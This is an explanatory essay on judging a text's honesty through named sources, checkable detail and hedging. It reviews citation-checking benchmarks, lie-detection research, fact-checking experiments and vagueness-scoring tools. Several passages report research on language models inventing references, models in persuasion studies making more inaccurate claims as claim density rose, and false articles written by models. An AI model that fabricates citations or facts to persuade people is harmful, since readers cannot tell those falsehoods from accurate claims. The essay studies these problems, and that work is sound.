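A score that rewards names could penalise reporting that depends on whistleblowers. If an inspector reveals that the council falsified its bridge audit, naming the inspector might end their career. Spangher, Youn and colleagues note that articles on sensitive topics sometimes need unnamed sources.

A writer who doesn't name a source can still explain how the source knows. An article in Vincent and colleagues' sample, about the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributes an account of a video call to "three people who were on the call". Readers learn how many sources there were and why they would know, but can't question them, so the newspaper keeps most of the responsibility for the account. The journalist knows who the sources are, and often an editor does too.

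A fair scorer would give partial credit for such a description and record separately whether the article explains the need for anonymity. Vincent and colleagues suggest a separate category for unnamed individuals whose anonymity the article doesn't explain. This would distinguish the bridge inspector from an official who merely wanted to insult a rival without consequences. Two journalism experts warn in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Reading a Story With Unnamed Sources* that journalists can lose readers' trust by using unnamed sources too often or unnecessarily. Even a good explanation doesn't make an anonymous claim checkable, so it shouldn't earn the same score as a named source.

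Another objection is that people giving first-hand testimony, such as a surveyor who measured the crack in the north pier or a scientist reporting a new experiment, have no earlier source to cite. Mor-Lan and colleagues' labels would put the surveyor's claim among facts without a source, alongside claims that a writer had made up.

When authors report their own observations, they are the source. A scorer should give credit if the text identifies the author and makes clear how the author could know, for example "I measured the crack in the bridge on 3 May from the inspection platform." The same sentence on an unsigned web page deserves less credit, because nobody can ask the writer for the measurements. A signature alone is not enough, so a columnist who signs an article about the bridge but has never visited it still needs another source.

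### Invented citations

A writer can also get credit for citing a source that doesn't exist. Language models have made this easier because they can produce fake references with plausible titles, authors and journals. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a large test of software for catching these references, along with a new system for doing so.

For one part of the test, the researchers altered real references by replacing important words in titles, adding or removing authors, changing journals and years, or making up identifiers. The other part comes from actual academic papers and similar records, and has 2,889 correct references and 467 that were invented or contained errors.

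Their system extracts the details of each reference and checks whether it has verified the same one before. If not, it searches the web and then, where necessary, scholarly databases. The basic rule is

S = T × A × U × V × Y

Each letter stands for one field (title, authors, identifier, venue or year) and is 1 if that field is consistent with the record and 0 if it isn't. A single zero makes the reference "fake", although the rules allow for differences such as a preprint that later appeared in a journal. This is useful for finding errors, but it puts a real paper cited with a wrong author in the same class as an invented paper.

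The table gives results for the references from actual papers.

| System | Faulty references caught | Correct references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% |

The general-purpose models are no longer current. Shi and colleagues also found that such models did not reliably search for a reference even when told to, so skipped searches may explain part of their poor performance.

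Results on the altered references predicted some of these figures poorly. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in that part of the test. The researchers argue that the two parts are very similar because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72% of the faulty references in both. But its false alarm rate rose from 17% in the artificial test to 47% in real papers. Correct references in real papers seem to be messier than those in the artificial test.

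Even a 5% false alarm rate matters when invented references are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 references are faulty. At CiteAudit's rates, the system would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 510 correct ones, so only 16% of its warnings would be right. It could save an editor a lot of work by narrowing the search, but a person should check each flagged reference before accusing an author of inventing it.

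### Real citations that don't support the claim

CiteAudit compares bibliographic details, so a paper on bridge paint could pass every check even if an author cites it for a claim about bridge collapses. Finding this error requires reading the source.

An answer can link to a good newspaper and still misreport the article. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers told six chatbots to cite any sources they used to answer questions about the news. Between 85% and 98% of the answers included at least one link, but how often a chatbot cited sources did not predict its accuracy.

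*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a more direct method for checking citations in research reports by language models. A program finds each citation and the sentence it belongs to, then fetches the cited page. Evaluators score every pair on three aspects of quality. Scoring each pair shows which claim has a bad citation, whereas a single score for the report could hide it among dozens of good ones.

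The evaluators may themselves be language models, so their judgement needs testing too. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests models on 624 pairs of claims and citations with human-reviewed labels. The pairs cover 25 topics, from sourdough baking to black holes, which makes it harder for a model to do well just because it knows one subject. But they all come from a single report that the researchers designed to be difficult, so models may score differently on ordinary articles.

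### What to check beyond the name

For sentence A, a careful checker would have at least four questions about the council's audit:

1. **Does it exist?** The council should have an audit with that date.
2. **Can readers get it?** A document on the council's website is more useful than one in a locked cabinet.
3. **Does it support the exact claim?** The audit might list 14 bridges that need repainting, which would make "needed repair" misleading.
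4. **Were its authors in a position to know?** Engineers who inspected all 60 bridges are better sources than a press officer who looked at photographs.

The last question is the hardest to automate, since it depends on the source's access, expertise and interests. A council that wants a repair grant may have a reason to overstate the damage. A genuine record also doesn't show that the publication citing it is reliable. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink slime networks are weaponizing FOIA* describes how "pink slime" networks, whose websites imitate local newspapers, use public-records requests. The records they obtain can be authentic even when the articles based on them are misleading.

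Checking every source in a large collection would take too long, but a scorer could grade all the attributions from the text alone and check a random sample of the sources. If 80 of 100 sampled claims named a source and only 60 of those sources supported the claim, the scorer should report both figures. Without the sample, the scorer can report only that the claims name sources, not that the sources support them.

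## Does checkable detail indicate honesty?

Since nobody can check every source in a large collection, it is tempting to treat checkable detail as a sign of honesty in itself. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Honest authors have details to give, because they saw the event, took the measurement or read the document.
2. Dishonest authors avoid details that could expose them.
3. Checkable detail is therefore a sign of an honest author.

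Suppose one engineer inspects a bridge while another stays at home and makes up a report. The honest engineer can write that the lock-keeper opened the gate at 9.40. If the dishonest one wrote that, the lock-keeper might deny it, so writing that the bridge "appeared sound" seems safer.

Vagueness is safer only if someone might ask the lock-keeper and if getting caught would hurt. A dishonest author who cares only about personal gain will add a false detail when

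b > pc + k

Here b is the value of the extra credibility, p is the chance that someone checks the detail and exposes it, c is the cost of exposure, and k is the effort of making the detail up. If the detail is worth £100, exposure would cost £10,000 and the effort is negligible, the author does better to leave the invented detail out whenever the chance of exposure is above 1%. The owner of an anonymous website loses little by exposure, and so has much less reason to avoid inventing details.

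How much a detail should influence a reader depends on how often honest and dishonest authors give one:

odds of honesty afterwards = odds before × P(detail | honest) / P(detail | dishonest)

If honest authors give a certain kind of detail 60% of the time and dishonest authors give it 30% of the time, finding it raises the odds that an author is honest from even to 2 to 1. If dishonest authors also give it 60% of the time, finding it doesn't change the odds.

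### The verifiability approach

Psychologists have tested this reasoning with a lie detection method called the verifiability approach. As Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) describe it in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, coders read a suspect's statement and count the details about what the person perceived, where and when. They call a detail verifiable if it involves an identifiable companion or witness, or if a record such as a card payment or camera footage might confirm it.

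A claim to have bought a sandwich at a particular counter at a known time is checkable, because an investigator could find the person who served it. A claim to have dropped a cigarette on wet grass because a rabbit ran past is vivid but not checkable.

In *The verifiability approach*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not. They warned half the participants beforehand that someone would check whether their statements were verifiable. Among those warned, truth-tellers gave 17.9 verifiable details on average and liars 7.0. The warning led truth-tellers to give more verifiable details but had no such effect on liars.

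*The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021) and *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) are meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. They express the gap between truth-tellers and liars as d or g, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (g includes a correction for small samples).

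| | Palena and colleagues | *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons pooled | 20 | 28 |
| Truth-tellers' lead in verifiable details | g = 0.42 | d = 0.49 |
| Truth-tellers' lead in the share of details that are verifiable | g = 0.49 | d = 0.49 |
| Do liars give more unverifiable details? | No evidence | No evidence |
| What the lead in verifiable details depended on | Forewarning; whether the statement described an event | Larger for alibis; smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible |

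These patterns fit the inequality fairly well. A warning raises the expected chance of a check, and a suspect whose alibi is disproved faces serious consequences. An incentive to appear credible makes each convincing detail more useful to a liar. But experiments that differ in their incentives also differ in other ways, so the fit is only suggestive. The two analyses also drew on the same small literature and probably share many experiments.

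The result for incentives suggests that the method would work less well on published writing, because most people who publish falsehoods very much want readers to believe them.

### How much a gap of 0.49 reveals

A gap of 0.49 is useful for testing a theory but weak for judging one person. Suppose that the numbers of verifiable details given by truth-tellers and liars both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Then

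overlap = 2Φ(−d/2) ≈ 81%

chance that a random truth-teller outscores a random liar = Φ(d/√2) ≈ 64%

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Tossing a coin would pick out the truth-teller 50% of the time. With equal numbers of truth-tellers and liars, the best possible cut-off would classify about 60% of statements correctly.

Under the same assumptions, a reader who starts with even odds that a statement is honest should raise that estimate only to 53% if it has as many verifiable details as the average truth-teller gives. If the number of details is two standard deviations above the average liar's, the estimate should rise to about 70%. These figures are approximate because real counts aren't normally distributed, since they can't fall below zero and a few people give a great many details.

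Investigators complain that nobody can say how many details make a statement credible, because some people talk more than others and some events offer more to describe (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021, *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*).

Vrij and colleagues suggest counting complications instead, such as failing to find a friend at first because he was waiting at another entrance. Truth-tellers led liars by 0.51 to 0.62 in complications, compared with 0.28 to 0.45 in details of all kinds. Complications are therefore a better sign of honesty, but still far from enough to decide a case.

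### Does it matter whether the details are checkable?

Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues report that, until 2021, every published experiment on the verifiability approach had at least one of the approach's three inventors as an author. They therefore repeated the 2014 experiment with forewarning, and registered their hypotheses and coding rules before collecting data. Registering these in advance matters because flexible coding of statements can produce false positives, according to *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025).

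Thirty-four of the 72 participants stole a statistics exam from a university mailbox and copied it. The other 38 spent 15 minutes on ordinary business around campus. An experimenter then told them all that they were suspects and that an interviewer would check their details. Each wrote a statement claiming to have done nothing unusual. Those the interviewer believed would enter a draw for €35.

| Average number of details | Truth-tellers | Liars | d |
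|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable | 17.6 | 13.8 | 0.38 |
| Total | 24.8 | 17.6 | 0.80 |

The gap between truth-tellers and liars in verifiable details was less than half the 1.14 found in the original experiment, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.98. The total number of details separated the two groups better than the number of verifiable details did. This was also true in the original data, where the gap in total details was 1.56.

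The liars gave fewer details of both kinds, verifiable and unverifiable, as people would if they had less to remember. This does not fit well with the theory that liars avoid exposure, which predicts that they would leave out verifiable details in particular and perhaps add unverifiable ones to compensate. The share of verifiable details was also not significantly higher among truth-tellers here, although both meta-analyses found that it was. So the evidence that honest people have more to tell is stronger than the evidence that liars are careful about what others can check.

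The liars may have seen little reason to be careful, because only 46% of the participants thought the interviewer was likely to check their details. Among those 33 people, the gap in verifiable details was 0.64, but the group was too small to show that expecting a check made a difference.

Later work also found little advantage in asking about checkability instead of detail. In nine studies, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, had people judge true and false accounts. In two of the studies, the researchers averaged many people's ratings of each statement and used the averages to classify it:

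| What people rated | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Honesty, using any clue they liked | 50–52% |
| Verifiability | 69–70% |
| Amount of detail | 65–67% |

The averages came from a crowd, so one reader would probably do worse. In two other studies, individuals who judged statements by detail alone were right 59% and 66% of the time. The best result came from live interviews with 44 people, where interviewers rated detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored at least 6. They were right about 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall.

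In a survey reported in BBC Science Focus's *How to actually catch a liar*, 72% of experts agreed that liars give fewer details than truth-tellers.

### Politicians after a fact-check

Politicians offer a test outside the laboratory because they choose their own false statements and may lose votes for them. In a 2012 experiment, Nyhan and Reifler sent some American state legislators letters about the electoral risks of misleading statements. According to Pacific Standard's *Fact Checking Might Make Politicians More Honest*, the researchers randomly assigned 1,169 politicians to receive these letters, letters that mentioned a study of accuracy but not fact-checking, or no letters. News outlets were less likely to question the statements of politicians who had received the warning, but the researchers found no significant effect on how often fact-checkers questioned these politicians' accuracy.

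Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, tested actual fact-checks instead of letters. They followed 55 Italian members of parliament for 16 weeks. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one politician who had made an incorrect statement the week before. The fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica then published a verdict on one such statement and tagged the politician on Twitter to make sure they knew about it.

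After being fact-checked, politicians made fewer incorrect statements, a drop of more than a quarter of a standard deviation that lasted up to eight weeks. They also made fewer statements overall, with no increase in correct ones, and a larger share of their statements were unverifiable. Only ten politicians were fact-checked, but a pilot study and observational data showed similar results, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

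This is better evidence than the mock thefts that people avoid checkable falsehoods when they expect scrutiny. It also shows how counting checkable claims can mislead. Suppose a politician makes ten checkable statements a week, two of them false, and replaces the false ones with slogans after a fact-check. The remaining eight are all true, so a reader has more reason to trust a checkable statement from this politician, but a score based on the number of checkable claims would fall from ten to eight.

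Only 2,257 of the 62,918 statements across the three datasets were verifiable, and about a fifth of those were incorrect.

### From interviews to web pages

The interview experiments differ from ordinary publishing because the participants all described the same short period and the experimenters asked them for as much detail as possible. An honest web author may leave details out to save space, protect someone's privacy or suit readers who don't want them. Texts also differ in subject and purpose, so a train timetable will contain more checkable detail than an honest essay about grief. Authors face different pressures too, which may be why companies with high emissions made more specific climate disclosures than those with low emissions.

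Liars in the experiments had ten minutes to prepare and could not look anything up, whereas a web author can spend a week copying real names, dates and addresses from other sites. The experimenters also told participants to lie, with only a small prize at stake. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that liars with more at stake may add details to seem credible, and that other clues may work better for fake news. Even a perfect lie detector would miss honest mistakes, such as a false figure that a blogger believed and copied.

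An interviewer can also question the suspect about a detail, whereas most readers of a web page will never contact its author. If the author knows this, the chance of exposure in the inequality is close to zero.

### Fluent fabrication

Language models make it almost effortless to add detail, because they can supply a plausible date or statistic, or invent a reference, in less than a second. If a reader exposes a mistake, the model faces no penalty, and the person running it may face one only if readers can identify them.

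In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The researchers tested eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals. The most effective was having the model supply facts and evidence.

The researchers also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The number of checkable claims per conversation strongly predicted persuasion, and the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate.

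The table compares the average set-up with the most persuasive ones. The last two columns are rough calculations from the others.

| Set-up | Checkable claims per conversation | Share inaccurate | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.6 | 16.0% | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Most persuasive | 22.1 | 29.7% | 15.5 | 6.6 |

People in the most persuasive conversations therefore read about three times as many accurate claims as average and about seven times as many inaccurate ones. A version of GPT-4o showed the same pattern when only its instructions changed. When told to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Otherwise it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

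The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. Denser answers were probably less accurate because a model pushed to produce more facts runs short of good ones. Density and inaccuracy don't always go together, though. Among models with identical conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

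A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), separated the amount of information from the skill of the persuader. It compared models with people, including world champion debaters. Without limits on length or speed, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and were more persuasive than every group of people. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them.

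The limits also made the replies shorter and slower, so they changed more than the number of claims. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These figures describe group averages, so the link would be much weaker in any single conversation.

Listeners were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. Checkable detail made people more willing to believe, although hardly any could have checked 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

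The models' task in these experiments was to persuade, not necessarily to deceive, and in the 2026 study some were more accurate than the human persuaders. A high claim density therefore shows how much the author has given readers to check, not that the text is false.

### False articles full of checkable claims

A more direct test is to look at articles that are meant to be false. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, examined news-style articles by seven language models on subjects such as measles, inflation and wildfires. They rated each article's checkability on a five-point scale:

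| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing but opinion or rhetoric that nobody could verify |
| 2 | Mainly opinion, with a few things to check |
| 3 | Some specific claims among vague or rhetorical ones |
| 4 | Mainly specific claims that someone could check |
| 5 | Packed with separate claims, each of which could prove false |

The researchers adjusted a language model's instructions so that its ratings would match human judgements, then had it give the ratings. Neither the model nor the human raters looked anything up. A separate program with web search then tested whether the claims had support.

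The researchers divided the fabricated articles into seven sets. The average checkability of each set, converted to a percentage, ranged from 78% to 99%, or about level 4 and above. The share of claims with support ranged from 10% to 53%. The set with the highest checkability had support for only 13% of its claims, while the set with the lowest had support for 40%. The rank correlation between checkability and support, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.29, but seven sets are too few for this to be evidence of a link in either direction.

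Some claims for which the program found no support may still be true, because it could search only public web pages. The researchers also didn't rate the checkability of comparable honest articles, so the results don't show how much the two differ. But if false articles can score 99%, honest ones can score only slightly higher.

The researchers also rated how much each article relied on the authority of named agencies, reports and experts, and found that this rating was largely unrelated to whether the claims had support. The fabricated articles often combined real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with invented people, so a reader who looked up only the institution would find that it exists.

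Checking generated articles costs far more than writing them. An article cost about 1.5 US cents to generate and 18 cents to check, and for the cheapest model, checking cost 169 times as much as writing. Inventing a detail therefore takes almost no effort, and the chance that somebody checks it may fall as the number of articles grows.

### Misleading with true details

An author can also mislead using only true details. Suppose the council in the bridge example publishes this statement: "The audit of 12 March 2024 found that 46 of our 60 bridges needed no repair, and no bridge has closed since 1998." Both claims are true and easy to check, but the council leaves out that the other 14 bridges carry most of the town's traffic and that its engineers have recommended closing three of them.

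A resident would probably conclude that the bridges are in good condition. That conclusion is false, but it appears nowhere in the text. This dishonest author has no reason to avoid checkable details, since every check will confirm them. Checking may even make the resident more confident in the false conclusion.

Huang and colleagues also had models rewrite true articles to make them misleading. About 96% of the claims in the originals had support. Across the sets of rewritten articles, average checkability ranged from 80% to 97%, and the share of claims with support ranged from 25% to 83%. So the articles in the best-supported set were misleading as a whole even though most of their claims had support.

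Spot checks can easily miss this. If 83% of an article's claims have support and a checker picks five at random, the chance that all five have support is about 39%. The rewritten articles also kept many of the names and institutions from the originals, so a checker might have to compare the two versions to notice what had changed.

One remedy is to write down the main conclusion a reader would draw and check that as well. For the council's statement, the annotator might write "The bridges are in good condition" and then read the whole audit, including the pages on the other 14. Annotators already do something similar when they label rhetorical questions by the claims they imply. They might disagree more about the conclusion of a long article, and finding an omission requires knowledge from outside the text.

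### When the inference holds

Checkable detail is reasonable evidence of honesty when the author expects a check and would suffer from failing it. The evidence is stronger if the detail would be hard to invent and the reader can compare similar texts. These conditions vary widely between kinds of text. The entries below are judgements, not measurements.

| Text | Chance of a check | Cost of exposure | Value of checkable detail as a sign of honesty |
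|---|---|---|---|
| Alibi naming a witness, given to the police | High | High | Moderate |
| Signed research paper with public data | Moderate in an active field | High | Moderate |
| Politician's claim just after a fact-check | Fairly high | Moderate | Moderate |
| Anonymous web page | Low | Almost none | Little |
| Mass-produced articles by a language model | Very low | Almost none | Almost none |

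A columnist who writes under a real name may still lose nothing by making errors if readers don't care about them, and a scientist in an obscure field may expect nobody to repeat the experiment. A known record of surviving checks is better evidence, because it shows that people check this author's claims and that the claims have held up.

Editors and platforms can create these conditions. In the earlier example, a false detail was worth £100 and exposure would cost £10,000, so the author had reason to leave it out if the chance of exposure was above 1%. Suppose an editor checks 2% of all details at random and catches three quarters of the false ones. The chance of exposure is then 1.5%, which is enough to deter this author. If exposure costs only £1,000, the editor would have to check more than 13% of the details to deter the author.

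## Scoring a whole document for checkability and hedging

A document score is one number or label for a whole text. An editor with time to check only a few articles needs such a score to choose them, and a company that trains language models needs one to choose among millions of web pages. One scoring method extracts the text's claims, labels each of them and combines the labels. The other uses a language model to rate the whole text against a written rubric.

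### From claims to a score

Scoring by claims takes five steps:

1. Split the text into claims, leaving out questions, orders and expressions of feeling.
2. Use the rest of the document to fill in what each claim refers to.
3. Merge repeated claims, so that a text gains nothing by giving the same figure four times.
4. Label each claim for whether others could check it, whether it contains a hedge and whether it names a source.
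5. Combine the labels, usually by dividing a count by some measure of the text's size.

The first step can greatly change the result. Sentence A from the bridge example, "The council's audit of 12 March 2024 found that 14 of 60 bridges needed repair", could count as one claim or as three: the council has an audit with that date, it has 60 bridges, and 14 of them needed repair. Joko and colleagues used two extraction methods on the same chatbot replies, and one found nearly three times as many claims as the other.

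Extractors also miss some claims, as language models did when extracting claims from companies' stock market filings. If a program misses a third of all claims at random, its estimate of the share that are checkable stays about right, but its count of checkable claims per page is a third too low.

The choice of denominator matters too. Suppose a council publishes a short notice and a long report about the same bridge:

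| | Notice | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 | 1,000 |
| Claims | 5 | 40 |
| Checkable claims | 4 | 20 |
| Checkable claims per 100 words | 4 | 2 |
| Share of claims that are checkable | 80% | 50% |

The notice scores better on both of the last two rows, but the report gives readers five times as many claims to check. Dividing by words also lowers the scores of authors who explain their reasoning, because explanations add many words but few checkable claims. Dividing by claims avoids this, but a page of exhortations with a single dated fact would score 100%. The share of claims is the better measure of whether authors commit themselves, as long as the scorer also reports the number of claims per 100 words.

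### Factual density

Factual density is the number of facts in a text divided by its length. Lioma, Larsen and colleagues (2016) calculated it in *A Study of Factuality, Objectivity and Relevance* with software that extracts facts in three parts, such as (Poe, was born in, Boston). They trained a classifier to tell 2,000 of Wikipedia's best articles from 2,000 others. The classifier used the density, the number of facts, the number of words and the most predictive individual facts, and it was right 90.3% of the time. Wikipedia's best articles tend to be long, so the word count may explain much of that accuracy.

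Adding the classifier's score to a search engine improved the precision of web results by more than 10%. A second score, for objectivity, was less successful. It depended heavily on the absence of opinionated words, and it rated about 94% of the web pages as highly objective. Many of these pages were spam, and Lioma and colleagues suspect that long strings of keywords caused the high scores. A list of product names expresses few opinions, just as sentence C ("Our bridges are in a shocking state") contains no hedges.

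A recent version has a language model do the extraction. DeMarco (2026), in *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG*, developed it for systems that look up medical documents before answering a question. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the claims in an abstract and gives each one a score from 0.2 to 1. A precise, quantified claim gets 1, while "Good nutrition supports overall wellness" gets 0.2. The density of a document is then

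FD = sum of the claims' scores / number of words

The scores measure how specific and verifiable the claims are, and DeMarco notes that a false claim can get the full 1. The method penalizes hedges more than it should. The scale gives 0.6 to "Vitamin D may correlate with improved outcomes", and the extraction prompt includes an instruction to discard hedged language. Sentence B, "The audit suggests that 14 of the 60 bridges probably need repair before 2027", might therefore get 0.6 or nothing.

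The formula turned out to measure mostly brevity. Density had a correlation of −0.86 with length, so length accounted for about 75% of its variation. DeMarco corrected this by comparing each document only with others of similar length:

FD* = w × (FD − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of density for documents in the same length group, and w is a weight between 0.9 and 1 that depends on the type of source.

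| Length group | Average density (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 288 words | 0.1149 | 0.0317 |
| 289 to 500 words | 0.0329 | 0.0300 |
| More than 500 words | 0.0150 | 0.0100 |

After the correction, the score's correlation with length was −0.39 (p = 0.07). DeMarco calls the new score independent of length because this correlation was not statistically significant. But the published p-values imply a sample of only about 22 documents. In the full collection of 600 abstracts, a correlation of that size would be clearly significant.

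The averages in the table seem to come from the same small sample, and they don't fit the full collection. The 200 abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical treatments, yielded about 60 claims each, with an average score of 0.92. Even if each abstract were as long as the longest text in the collection (1,477 words), their average density would be about 0.037, more than two standard deviations above the supposed average for long documents. The corrected score moved Cochrane reviews to the top of the search results. DeMarco presents this as a success, but the poorly fitting averages may partly explain it.

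Sharp boundaries between length groups also make scores jump when a document's length barely changes. For example, a 288-word document whose claims' scores add up to 23 has a corrected score of −1.1 before weighting. Adding one word moves it into the next group and raises that score to +1.6. A smooth curve for the expected density at each length would avoid the jump.

### VAGO: names against vague words

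VAGO, a program for French and English, doesn't extract claims at all. It compares the number of named entities in a sentence with the number of vague terms. Icard, Claveau and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring vagueness and subjectivity in texts*, define the ratio as

R = P / (P + V)

where P counts people, places, institutions, dates and numbers, and V counts words from a list of vague terms. The list covers four kinds of vagueness:

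- **Approximation:** words such as "approximately", which loosen an exact expression.
- **Generality:** words such as "some" and "at most", which have precise meanings but leave out how many.
- **Degree:** adjectives on a single scale, such as "big" and "old".
- **Combination:** adjectives that mix several standards, such as "beautiful" and "intelligent".

At the time of the study, 1,570 of the 1,640 terms were in the last group. A sentence about Joseph Bonaparte with nine entities and one vague word, "important", scores 9/10. "To quickly cure Covid-19, one must take an excellent herbal decoction" has one entity and two vague words, so it scores 1/3. A text's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

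The table shows the ratio, calculated by hand, for each of the bridge sentences. Sentence E gives the thickness of a hinge pin, and sentence F is the false rumour that the council cancelled every inspection last year to pay for the mayor's car. The last column uses a later definition from *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026), which leaves numbers and dates out of the ratio and counts them in a separate objectivity score.

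| Sentence | Entities counted | Vague terms counted | 2023 ratio | 2026 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "12 March 2024", "14", "60" | None | 3/3 = 1 | 0/0 |
| B | "14", "60", "2027" | "probably" | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0/1 = 0 |
| C | None | "shocking" | 0/1 = 0 | 0/1 = 0 |
| D | None | "some", "a number of" | 0/2 = 0 | 0/2 = 0 |
| E | "12 millimetres" | None | 1/1 = 1 | 0/0 |
| F | "last year" | "every" | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0/1 = 0 |

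These counts assume the English list includes "probably" and "every", since the French list has their equivalents. "Thick" in E doesn't count, because VAGO ignores adjectives of degree that come with a measurement.

The 2023 ratio correctly ranks A above B, and both above C and D. It also penalises B's hedge much less than a simple hedge count would. The 2026 ratio is useless here because none of the sentences names a person, place or organisation. It is undefined for A and E, so a scorer would need a rule for sentences with neither entities nor vague terms. "No bridge failed" could well be another such sentence under either definition, although a single failed bridge would refute it.

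Counting "every" as vague is a mistake for this purpose, because "every bridge" rules out more than "most bridges". The same problem affects superlatives. Icard and colleagues ran VAGO on ten sentences from a Pew Research Center survey, and it classed three of the five factual ones as opinion. One of the three was the claim that health care costs per person in the United States are the highest in the developed world, which anyone with the figures can check.

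The ratio correlates weakly with falsehood. In *A Multi-Label Dataset of French Fake News*, Icard, Maine and colleagues (2024) had eight people label 100 articles from French sources that rating organisations consider unreliable. The annotators marked an article as "fake news" if it described at least one false or exaggerated fact. The table gives the correlations between the labels and the scores from a neural network that imitates VAGO.

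| Label | Ratio of entities to vague terms | Vagueness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | −0.380 | 0.294 |
| Fake news | −0.261 | 0.134 (not significant) |
| False information | −0.303 | 0.080 (not significant) |

A correlation of −0.261 means that the ratio accounts for about 7% of the variation in "fake news" labels. The link might be stronger in a collection that also included reliable newspapers. The labels are the annotators' judgements, and the annotators included the study's designers. Still, comparing vague words with names and numbers predicted falsehood slightly, whereas counting vague words alone didn't predict it reliably. The ratio was best at picking out opinionated articles, many of which contained nothing false.

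### Why hedges and checkability should be crossed

A simple way to combine the labels from the fourth step is to add one point if a claim is checkable and subtract one if it is hedged. Claim A then scores 1, B and C both score 0, and D scores −1. B and C should not tie, because events could embarrass B's author but not C's.

Adding fails because the effect of a hedge depends on the claim it belongs to. In B, "probably" tells readers how far to rely on a definite prediction. In D, "Some experts say that a number of bridges may need attention", there is no definite prediction to rely on, and the hedges only make the author harder to pin down. Hedging a definite claim is calibration, and hedging an indefinite one is evasion. The two labels should therefore be crossed:

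| | No hedge | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Definite claim | Commitment, as in A: 1 point | Calibration, as in B: 1 point |
| Indefinite claim | Confident vagueness, as in C: 0 points | Evasion, as in D: −1 point |

If x is 1 for a definite claim and 0 otherwise, and h is 1 for a hedged claim and 0 otherwise, then

points = x − h + xh

The last term cancels the one-point penalty for hedging when the claim is definite. The document's score is the average over all its claims and ranges from −1 to 1.

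A claim is "definite" here if evidence available to others could count against it. Annotators should judge this with the hedge left in. If only two bridges have needed repair by 2027, that counts against B despite its "probably". No comparable evidence would count against "Fourteen bridges may need repair", so that claim is indefinite even though it contains a number. A stated probability is definite because others can score it once the outcome is known.

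Two invented passages about a closed swimming pool show how the score works. Each makes six claims.

> The Mill Lane pool closed on 4 May. The floor at the deep end has probably dropped by 3 centimetres. A leaking drain is the most likely cause. Repairs should cost between £200,000 and £250,000, and there is a 70% chance that the pool will reopen by September. Swimmers have been wonderful.

> The Mill Lane pool closed on 4 May. The building is a disgrace. It opened in 1974. Management has failed the town. Some people say the problems may go back a long way. Families deserve far better.

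| | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Definite, no hedge | 1 | 2 |
| Definite, hedged | 4 | 0 |
| Indefinite, no hedge | 1 | 3 |
| Indefinite, hedged | 0 | 1 |
| Share of claims with a hedge | 67% | 17% |
| Score from adding | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Score from crossing | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Hedge counting ranks the second passage higher, and adding ranks the two equally. Crossing ranks the first higher because its author has made a measurement, a diagnosis, an estimate and a forecast that could all prove wrong. Neither passage names a source, which a scorer should record separately.

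The point values are a judgement, and nobody has tested them on real documents. Someone who thinks confident vagueness is as bad as evasion could give both −1, which would lower the scores to 0.67 and −0.33. "Evasion" describes the effect on readers, not the author's motive, because an honest author may have nothing more definite to say. For both reasons, it makes sense to publish the four counts along with the score.

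Short texts will have unreliable scores. If two annotators disagree about whether one hedged claim is definite, their points for it differ by 2, so their scores for a six-claim passage differ by 0.33. In a document with 60 claims, the same disagreement makes their scores differ by only 0.03.

### Language models as raters

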